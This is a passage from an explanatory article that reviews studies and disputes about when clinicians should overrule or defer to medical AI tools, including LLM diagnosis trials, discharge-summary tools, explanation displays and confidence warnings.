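Others see resistance as a sign that the tool is faulty. In 2023, UC Davis Health in California introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, told Scientific American that its alerts were vague and often led nowhere. Managers said it could help detect strokes caused by bleeding, but Beebe objected that changes in these vital signs come late in such a stroke. The sensor did not measure earlier signs, such as slurred speech. Beebe felt that managers saw nurses who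 asked questions as resistant to technology.

After about a year, the hospital dropped the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring, which was broadly the nurses' complaint too. If managers had only tried to increase compliance, nurses would have spent more time responding to alerts that added little.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) argues that overrides contain information, but not always about the tool. It proposes five types of override and illustrates them mainly with a recommendation to start a heart failure drug.

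| Type of override | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has stopped taking a medicine, but the record doesn't show it | The tool lacks information |
| Judgment | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is high | The recommendation may be wrong |
| Workflow | The doctor has no time to counsel the patient until next week | The clinician agrees but can't act now |
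| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The tool doesn't account for local rules |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug | The clinician needs support |

Suppose 35 of 50 primary care clinicians reject the drug because they lack experience with it. A system that treated every override as a correction would stop recommending a beneficial treatment. Singh and colleagues therefore want software to learn about the clinicians as well as the recommendations. Their proposal has no outcome data yet, and it comes from Altitude, a company that works on this kind of software. The software would have to infer the type of each override, since clinicians don't label them. Singh and colleagues would exclude workflow overrides from training, but a hospital should still look at them, because they may show that staff lack time to follow good advice.

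### The British discharge-summary dispute

Both views appear in a dispute over an AI tool that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell patients and their GPs what happened in hospital. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London has used the tool since August 2025, and the NHS plans to offer it nationally. A group that advises on the NHS data platform hosting the tool saw a demonstration that September. According to the minutes (NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Check and Challenge Group*, 2025), members warned that the tool might leave out clinically important information. A GP also questioned its classification as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk category.

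In March 2026, the Royal College of GPs called for an independent safety evaluation of an AI discharge summary tool before any wider rollout. It wanted the tool tested in varied settings, including busy ones, and the findings published in full. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026) also quotes the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union. The BMA had been assured that a human would sign off every summary but was still concerned about the speed of the rollout.

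The hospital answered at a meeting in April, recorded in NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026). A BMA representative asked how a general-purpose LLM could be suitable for clinical documents. The hospital's team replied that clinicians had led the design, that the tool only drafts text, and that clinicians review and sign every summary. Clinicians still write some sections themselves, including the explanation of medication changes. The team reported time savings of 30% to 40%, better summaries and no safety problems in its audits. A member from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, argued that clinicians' use of AI outside NHS control was the greater risk.

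Sign-off is the weakest part of this answer because clinicians who review AI drafts often miss errors, as they did in the pediatric emergency trial described earlier. The GPs are also in a different position from a doctor who dislikes a new tool, because they receive the summaries and may have to treat a patient without knowing that something is missing.

The hospital's argument is stronger when it compares the tool with current practice, because doctors' own summaries are often poor. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a separate study of 1,294 hospital stays, half with summaries by GPT-4o-mini and half with the clinicians' original summaries. Twelve doctors, who did not know which summaries were by AI, approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. They also judged the AI summaries less likely to contain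 potentially harmful omissions or inaccuracies.

That study tested a different application, so it doesn't establish whether the Chelsea and Westminster tool is safe. But it does show that delay could harm patients if they continue to receive worse summaries. The doctors pointed to missing evidence rather than a proven fault, so an independent evaluation would address their objections better than a campaign to persuade them to trust the tool.

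### Why doctors still use chatbots

Many British doctors already use chatbots that have had less scrutiny than the discharge tool. In the Royal College of Physicians survey, 69% of 305 physicians said they used personal access to tools such as ChatGPT for clinical questions. Baker reports in *Your GP is probably using ChatGPT. The NHS needs to clamp down* that 99% of GPs in another survey had used a general-purpose AI tool at least once to help diagnose a patient, and that almost a quarter were ignoring bans. Baker works for Tandem Health, which sells a medical AI assistant, so the 99% figure is best treated with caution.

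This apparent contradiction may arise partly because the people who object to one tool are not the same people who use another. Control over the tool also matters. Doctors choose when to consult a chatbot and what to ask, usually because they are unsure and an answer would help. A hospital alert appears when a rule or score triggers it, whether or not the doctor needs it. Doctors can also close a chatbot without giving a reason and use it privately, which avoids the penalty that Yang and colleagues found.

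The consequences also differ, because a doctor can discard a chatbot's answer before it affects anyone, while a hospital's score may determine staffing or trigger a protocol that a nurse has to follow. These differences don't make the chatbot more accurate, and it needs just as much evidence behind it. If a hospital's approved tool is slow and awkward, or it doesn't offer one, doctors may turn to chatbots that the hospital can't monitor.

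## When is a clinician right to overrule the tool?

Overruling a tool raises accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases and the clinician overrules it in 12. If 5 of those decisions correct an error and 7 replace a right answer with a wrong one, accuracy falls to 88% (90 + 5 − 7), even though the clinician caught half of the tool's ten errors.

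In the notation used earlier, overruling corrects a share e·d of all outputs and spoils a share (1 − e)·f. It therefore raises accuracy when the tool's error rate is above

e = f / (d + f).

In the example, d is 50% and f is 7.8%, so the break-even error rate is 13.5%. The same clinician would improve on a tool that was wrong 20% of the time. The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. It also assumes that a clinician who rejects a wrong answer finds the right one. That holds when there are only two options, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

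### What the clinician knows and the tool doesn't

The result changes if the clinician has information the tool lacks, for example that some patients have stopped taking a medicine that is still on their record. If the clinician again overrules 12 outputs, but 8 of them are wrong and 4 are right, accuracy rises to 94.

For a single patient, whether to overrule the tool depends on how strongly the extra information suggests an error. A tool that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 in its favor. If a fact is three times as common when the tool is wrong as when it is right, the probability of an error rises from 10% to 25%. That may justify another test, but the tool is still probably right. For overruling to be the better choice, the fact would have to be more than nine times as common when the tool is wrong. Something the clinician noticed in the same image is weaker evidence of an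 error, because the tool has already analyzed that image.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues measured how much such information helps in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from past patients' chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history or both. The AI used only the X-ray. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

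Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Seeing the AI's estimates made no significant difference, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists' own estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's when they could see them, but their accuracy improved only when the AI's estimate strongly indicated that a disease was absent. When the AI's estimate was in the middle of the range, they did worse, and the two effects canceled out.

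Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists combined the evidence. For a probability p, the log-odds are log[p/(1 − p)]. The radiologists behaved roughly as if

log-odds with AI = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × log-odds without AI,

where the AI's evidence is the log of how far its estimate raises the odds above the disease's usual rate. The weight of 0.26 means that they gave the AI too little influence. They also treated its estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

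Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a 20% probability of disease. The AI then estimates 40%, which is six times the odds at the 10% base rate. According to the model, the radiologist raises their estimate to 32%. If the AI was responding to the same shadow, it added little information, and the radiologist should hardly have changed their estimate. The same person can therefore rely too little on an AI in general and still be misled by it in particular cases.

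Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate. The AI dates from 2019, so the 78% is now mainly of historical interest. The mistakes in combining evidence may persist with newer AI, because they depend more on how radiologists reason than on how accurate the AI is.

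### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

The clearest example of under-reliance comes from *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 223 dermatologists rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. They then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers had made the AI wrong on five randomly chosen images, and the dermatologists knew it was about 80% accurate.

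The dermatologists were right 64% of the time before the AI's advice and 65% after it. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right 79% of the time. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in only 10% of cases. Their final answers avoided 490 of the AI's errors but were wrong in 1,251 cases where the AI was right.

These figures overstate how much the dermatologists' independence hurt their accuracy. The researchers counted an answer near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some of the 1,251 were expressions of doubt, while the AI always gave a clear rating. The dermatologists also had only a picture, whereas in a clinic they could ask how long the lesion had been there.

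The dermatologists' reluctance to change their answers also protected them from the AI's errors. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they abandoned their answer 14% of the time, compared with 54% in Hedman's eardrum study. Dermatologists specialize in skin lesions, and unlike Hedman's participants, they could see their first answer next to the AI's.

The table applies the break-even formula to this experiment and two described earlier.

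| Experiment | Tool's error rate (e) | Wrong advice rejected (d) | Right advice rejected (f) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues, mostly nurses | 52% | 50% | 16.5% | 25% |
| Festor and colleagues, intensive-care physicians | 33% | 83% | 29% | 26% |
| Küper and colleagues, dermatologists | 21% | 44% | 30% | 40% |

The nurses and the intensive-care physicians have nearly the same break-even point, because the physicians caught more errors but also rejected more correct advice. In both experiments, the tool was wrong often enough that overruling it helped on balance. But if the nurses kept the same rejection rates with a tool that was wrong 5% of the time, they would correct 25 errors per 1,000 outputs and reject more than 150 correct ones. They would probably become less suspicious of such a tool, which would reduce both numbers.

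### Physicians, language models and the two together

The best-known result of this kind for LLMs comes from a late 2023 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The trial gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes, with or without GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

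The physicians evidently did not benefit from much of what GPT-4 could have told them, but the trial does not show why. They may have rejected good suggestions, or they may have never received them because they asked poor questions, whereas the researchers had refined their own prompt before testing GPT-4 alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that nobody tested these explanations. The scoring may also have favored the LLM, since it gave points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, and an LLM can fill in every box without running out of time.

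Goh and colleagues warn against using the result to justify diagnosis without a physician. Clinicians had already selected and summarized the facts in each vignette, and doing that is a large part of the work with a real patient.

In a later trial by Goh's team, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five vignettes. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. This time the physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. So physicians can sometimes get most of the benefit of an LLM's advice, though the two trials differed in too many ways to tell what caused the different results.

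*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight comparisons of physicians and AI. The table shows seven of them.

| Task and AI model | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, 6 vignettes (GPT-4, 2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management reasoning, 5 vignettes (GPT-4, 2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
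| Right diagnosis in top ten, 302 published cases (PaLM 2, 2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Right diagnosis in top three, patient actors (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2026) | 68% | Not tested | 80% |
| Appropriate plan at first visit, patient actors (Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2026) | 72% | Not tested | 95% |
| Diagnosis from past emergency records, 311 cases (GPT-4o and o1-preview, 2026) | 78.1% | Not tested | 87.8% |
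| Exact or near diagnosis, 76 real emergency cases (o1, 2026) | 55.3% | Not tested | 67.1% |

AI alone did best in every row, but none of the four comparisons published in 2026 tested physicians and AI together. They show that an LLM can outperform physicians on these tasks, but not whether a physician who reviewed its answers would improve or worsen them. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the last column probably understates what current ones could do.

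The last row is the closest to ordinary care. Its percentages differ by only nine patients (51 versus 42 of 76). The model was given text but no scans, and the physicians it was compared with also gave their opinions on paper. In the two rows with patient actors, the physicians had to communicate by text chat, which they weren't used to.

Reviews that include clinicians working with AI report mixed results. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed 52 studies, found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, but that the team rarely achieved full complementarity, in which each makes up for the other's weaknesses. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with an LLM did not always outperform the LLM alone. However, *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*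 describes a 2025 study in which physicians' input improved LLMs' diagnoses of complex cases.

### Overruling on real patients

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines how radiologists used, in practice, an AI tool that checks CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The study covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at a US health system that introduced the tool between 2019 and 2022.

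Radiologists agreed with the tool 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% when it flagged one. Distrust of the tool's alarms could explain this gap, but so could good judgment. The paper cites a pooled sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86% for AI of this kind. If 15% of 1,000 patients had a clot, a tool with that accuracy would correctly flag 132 patients, wrongly flag 119, and miss clots in 18 of the 749 it cleared. About 47% of its flags would be wrong, compared with 2% of its all-clears, so a radiologist should overrule flags far more often.

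Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none. With the invented figures above, the first group could be close to the ideal rejection rate, but with a more specific tool they would dismiss many real clots. The study has no independent reading of each scan, so it's unclear which group was right. It's also unclear why the rejection rate fell from 30% in the first year to 12% by the second. Radiologists may have learned that the tool was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully.

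Follow-up scans provide partial evidence of whether radiologists were right to overrule the tool. Some patients had a second scan within 30 days after a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the tool had not flagged. For 54% of them, the radiologist and the tool agreed that the second scan showed no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of all patients returned for a second scan, and they were probably not typical. Death rates barely changed after the tool was introduced, which is reassuring about the system as a whole but doesn't show whether overruling the tool helped.

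### Should the better performer decide?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu question whether automation bias explains physicians' mistakes with LLMs. They propose that doctors should defer to an AI, scrutinize it or collaborate with it depending on how well the doctor and the AI each perform. The obvious way to apply this is to defer where the AI is clearly better, scrutinize it where the doctor is better and collaborate where they are close.

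According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that combining people and AI improved results when people were better than the AI and made them worse when the AI was better. A person who is less accurate than the AI will usually be wrong when they disagree with it, so they need to be very good at recognizing the cases where they are right.

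But a doctor can't apply the rule without knowing how well the AI performs on this kind of patient. *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, a 2026 study of nail disorders, found that 17 dermatologists were right in 70.6% of cases and four general-purpose chatbots in 25.0%. *Publicly Available Large Language Models for Trichoscopy* found a similar gap for magnified images of the scalp and hair, 58.1% to 18.2%. Deferring to a chatbot on nails because chatbots do well on written cases would usually be a mistake.

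The doctor's expertise also matters. Residents got 58.3% of the nail cases right, and nail experts got 85.0%. Neither study tested general practitioners, who see fewer of these disorders and might have less reason to overrule the chatbots.

A tool can also be accurate on average but work badly for one group of patients. In the hypothetical example below, the tool is more accurate than the clinician overall but much less accurate for one patient in ten.

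| | 900 typical patients | 100 patients in a smaller group | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Clinician | 85% | 85% | 85.0% |
| Tool for typical patients, clinician for the smaller group | 95% | 85% | 94.0% |

Always deferring to the tool is better than always ignoring it, but the smaller group would get 25 fewer correct decisions. A clinician who knew about the tool's weakness in that group could prevent this by overruling it only there. Knowing only that the tool was 91.5% accurate would give a clinician no reason to treat the smaller group differently.

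Hospitals often lack the data to identify groups of patients for whom a tool is less accurate. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* audited 1,230 lesions that an AI assessed at an NHS trust. Only 16 were from patients recorded as Asian and 4 from patients recorded as African. Even if the AI had made no mistakes on those lesions, its true error rate could be as high as 17% in the first group and 53% in the second (the upper limits of one-sided 95% confidence intervals). These samples are too small to show whether a dermatologist should defer to the AI for a Black patient.

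Deferring to whichever is better on average also leaves much of the potential benefit unused, because the clinician and the tool fail on partly different cases. In the example from Amoei and colleagues described earlier, the clinician working alone is right in 60 of the 75 cases that the LLM gets wrong. Always deferring to the LLM would lose those 60 correct answers.

Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to measure this overlap on its own cases, separately for different kinds of patients. When the clinician and the LLM disagree, they would send the case to a second clinician for an independent judgment. By their own calculations, this approach needs a lot of data. In their example, an LLM passes only if the audit has enough cases to show with confidence that it and the clinician are both wrong no more than 1.2 times as often as expected by chance. A pair whose errors were independent would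 pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could collect that many cases for each group of patients and repeat the audit whenever the software changes.

### Keeping a human decision when the tool is better

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* that having physicians correct AI will often make care worse. The opening of their article, which Khosla Ventures published online as *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, predicts that AI alone will probably outperform physicians, with or without AI, at five tasks, including diagnosis, choosing tests and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do some of this work alone by 2030. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

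The break-even rule supports part of their argument. As a tool improves, a physician has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn, so one who keeps overruling at the same rate eventually does more harm than good. But this is an argument against routine overruling, and a physician could respond by overruling less often.

Their evidence has gaps too. epocrates points out that nearly all of it comes from vignettes and simulations, and that two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. One runs an AI clinic company, and the other has invested in it and in OpenAI. The authors answer that the studies often tested older models without special setup, which would make AI look worse than it is. That is a fair point about diagnostic skill, but testing newer models on written cases still wouldn't show how they handle real patients, who may forget to mention a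 symptom.

The physician Sumant Ranji objects that better scores on individual tasks may not lead to better health. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an LLM-based tool improved clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The trial is a good reason to measure patient outcomes, but it is weaker evidence for keeping a physician in charge, because the tool assisted clinicians, and Emanuel's side could blame them for the lack of benefit.

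*Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* describes a 2026 article in which Zwaan and Rodman use a different standard, asking whether a clinician and an AI together reason better than a clinician alone. GPT-4 met that standard in the trial of management decisions, where it raised physicians' scores from 35.7% to 43.0%. Emanuel and his co-authors would instead compare the 43.0% with the 43.7% that GPT-4 scored by itself. Zwaan and Rodman's standard makes sense while a physician has to be involved anyway, but meeting it doesn't show that a physician should be involved.

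Patients may have their own reasons to want a clinician involved. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Axios, 2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. In a survey by Bracic and colleagues, the presence of a clinician was associated with greater trust in medical AI. If people avoid care that no clinician is responsible for, a more accurate system working alone could help fewer of them. But patients' preferences may change as they get used to AI, and clinicians can reassure patients without re-judging every output.

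A treatment decision also involves more than the question a tool answers. A tool that reads scans may be right that a patient has a clot in the lung, but the doctor still has to weigh the risk of bleeding from blood thinners and ask what the patient wants. A doctor who decides against the drug for those reasons hasn't overruled the reading. An LLM can also take such facts into account if someone tells it about them, so the doctor's advantage depends on who talks to the patient and what they find out. That advantage doesn't justify preferring the doctor's own reading of the scan to a more accurate tool's.

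## Do explanations, warnings and training help?

A remedy for over-reliance works if it raises the detection rate without raising the false rejection rate. Few studies report both rates. Most report overall accuracy, which can also rise because people follow a mostly accurate tool more often, including when it is wrong.

### Explaining an image reading

Clinicians might notice an AI tool's bad reasoning if it shows why it reached an answer. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a 2023 study. Hospital clinicians in 13 US states read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

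AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Standard AI predictions raised this to 75.9%, while systematically biased ones lowered it to 61.7%. When image-based explanations were added, accuracy was 77.4% with standard predictions and 63.9% with biased ones. The explanations recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost to bias, and this gain could be due to chance. Two thirds of the participants did not know that an AI could be biased by patients' demographics, so many may not have known what to look for.

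Heatmaps have done little better elsewhere. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, but a heatmap added less than a percentage point. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, radiologists often consulted a heatmap, but explanations made no significant difference to their errors. One likely reason is that a heatmap shows which area influenced the output, but not how the software interpreted it. If the software misclassifies a harmless lump as cancer, the heatmap may look the same as it would for a real cancer.

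Explanations that resemble a specialist's reasoning may be more useful. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with plain AI predictions and 82.7% with such explanations. With the explanations, 34 of the dermatologists did better but 20 did worse.

### Skin images judged by physicians and the public

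*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation. It is the preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the first of two experiments, 623 members of the public judged whether 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten images and wrong about two. Each participant saw one of four randomly chosen displays. The table shows how the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

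| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Explanation written by an LLM | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every display that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. This would be expected if explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers without helping them tell good answers from bad. The LLM's explanations still gave the best overall result because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same at other error rates, an LLM explanation would beat a prediction alone as long as the AI was wrong less than about 42% of the time.

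In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph, without any information about the patient. Unaided, they put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone helped most (25.8 points) and the LLM explanation least (17.7), though the difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw.

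Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, concludes that the clinicians caught the AI's errors. The evidence for this is weak, because physicians who were right only 11.5% of the time had little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would score the same.

The researchers also counted "deferential" participants, who got cases right only when the AI was right. This measure has a similar problem. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would get two cases wrong 78% of the time (0.885²), and could easily look deferential. The comparison with 320 medical students is more informative because they did the same task. The share who were deferential was about 7 percentage points higher among the students, after adjustment for expertise in skin disease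 and other differences.

Half of the participants in each experiment saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Among physicians with LLM explanations, this raised the proportion who were deferential by 19 points. Among the public, the average rise was 8.4 points and could be due to chance. Final accuracy was about the same in either order once participants had seen the same information, so Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* overstates the results when it describes the order as mattering almost as much as expertise. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

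LLM explanations did help the physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. Physicians who know when they are likely to be wrong can ask a colleague or order a test, neither of which the experiment allowed.

### Showing the reasoning step by step

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, comes closer to measuring the two rates that matter. The researchers asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without an LLM. The others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step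 reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

Radiologists who saw the LLM's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without an LLM, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the LLM's errors, but their figures for how often radiologists followed the advice suggest a different explanation.

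| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Wrong diagnosis rejected | Right diagnosis rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 69–75% | 10–19% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 20–37% | 12–25% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 70% | 6–9% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. When radiologists saw step-by-step reasoning, they rejected fewer correct diagnoses than they did with little or no explanation, but about as many wrong ones. This was an improvement, though it reduced under-reliance more than over-reliance. GPT-4 also made fewer mistakes when it had to reason in steps.

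Radiologists may not have examined the reasoning very closely either. When GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis for the wrong reasons, they followed it 94% of the time, compared with 91% when the reasons were right.

The ranked list did worst, although it resembles the way doctors normally work through a case. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options can look complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. The comparison between formats is rough because GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage on the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both right in all formats or both wrong in all formats.

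### More confidence, but no more accuracy

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that shows its evidence before the clinician decides. It underlines sentences in a child's record that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, counts them and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each read four real cases, two with the software and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation.

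They made the right decision 57% of the time with the software and 67% without it, a difference of only four decisions out of 42, which could easily be chance. Yet their average confidence was higher with the software, at 1.33 compared with 1.09 on a scale from 0 (not confident) to 2 (very confident), though the rise fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.058).

Nearly all of that rise came from participants who had not finished their medical training. Their confidence rose from 0.70 to 1.15, while their accuracy fell from 65% to 55%. Those who had finished training were already confident, and the software made little difference to them.

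The software gave wrong advice in only ten decisions. Trainees got all four of theirs wrong, and trained clinicians got four of six right. Participants were about as confident when the software was wrong (1.40) as when it was right (1.31). One record contained a sentence, left in by mistake, stating that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not. Two of the six participants who saw this suggestion made the right decision, compared with three of the six who read the same record without it. There were too few decisions to establish how often the software misled people, but there is no sign that visible evidence protected anyone.

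Leroy and colleagues propose displaying the model's certainty and training clinicians in AI literacy. Their study tested neither.

### A traffic light for doubtful advice

Displaying an AI tool's certainty could help because clinicians can't check everything, and a warning on the least certain outputs should direct them to the most likely errors. Evidence from outside medicine is mixed. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people managing simulated uncrewed vehicles did not use automated advice more accurately when they could see how confident the automation was. The paper notes that earlier experiments did find a benefit from graded alarms, and suggests that confidence information may matter more when people are doing other tasks at the same time, as clinicians usually are.

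The best medical test so far is a randomized trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which follows the team's earlier trial of wrong advice from ChatGPT. In the new trial, 72 physicians worked through six vignettes and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two warnings, one giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and the other rating each recommendation with a number and a colored light. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

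According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light depends on the average of three LLMs' confidence ratings for the recommendation. It is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual test accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. The table illustrates this with an invented test accuracy of 90%.

| Confidence of the three models | Average | Light |
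|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |
| 98%, 95%, 92% | 95% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 60% | 87% | Red |

Averaging protects against one model's misplaced confidence, but not against a mistake that all three make. The registration lists GPT-5.1 as one of the three, so the model that generates the recommendations also helps rate them. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from different companies, but LLMs tend to make similar errors.

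This matters more for real errors than for planted ones. The researchers wrote the planted errors, and an LLM that can answer correctly can spot them. But when an LLM has already made an error, other LLMs are more likely to make it too and show an orange or green light. The trial may therefore overstate how well the light would work in a clinic.

The light can also come on when the advice is good. An unusual but correct diagnosis may lower the models' confidence, and low confidence in a single model can be enough to turn the light red, as in the last row of the table. The threshold also depends on ChatGPT's test accuracy. If that accuracy rose to 96%, the light in the second row, where the average is 95%, would turn from orange to red even though the recommendation had not changed.

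A larger share of warnings would also be false in practice, for the same reason that most sepsis alerts are false. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights are correct. If only 5% are wrong, 30% of red lights are correct, and physicians might learn to ignore them.

As in the first trial, the scores cover all six vignettes, so they don't give a detection rate or a false rejection rate. If all of the benefit came from the three vignettes with wrong advice, physicians gained about 15 points on those. But the warnings might also have raised scores on the other three by reassuring physicians that the advice was sound, or lowered them by making physicians doubt it. The registration includes a plan to compare results by the color of the light, which would help show which of these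 happened.

Every physician in the warned group saw both warnings, so the trial also can't show which of them worked. That matters because a plain statement of ChatGPT's accuracy would be much cheaper than running three more models on each question. The session lasted only about 75 minutes, so the trial doesn't show whether physicians would still respond to the light after several months.

### General courses and practice on known failures

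Hospitals can teach clinicians how AI works in general and where it goes wrong, or have them practice on cases that their own tool gets wrong. Little evidence supports either approach.

All the physicians in both of Qazi's trials had taken a general course, lasting 20 hours in the first trial and at least 10 in the second. Wrong advice still lowered scores in the first trial, so the course did not fully protect physicians. But neither trial had an untrained group for comparison, so they can't show whether the course helped. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

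An experiment from the same period suggests an exception. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced missed alarms, while the others were only told that the system might fail. The first group later monitored the process more carefully and made fewer errors of omission. But they were no better at checking the system's diagnoses and made just as many errors of commission, so practice seems to have protected them only against the kind of failure they had practiced on.

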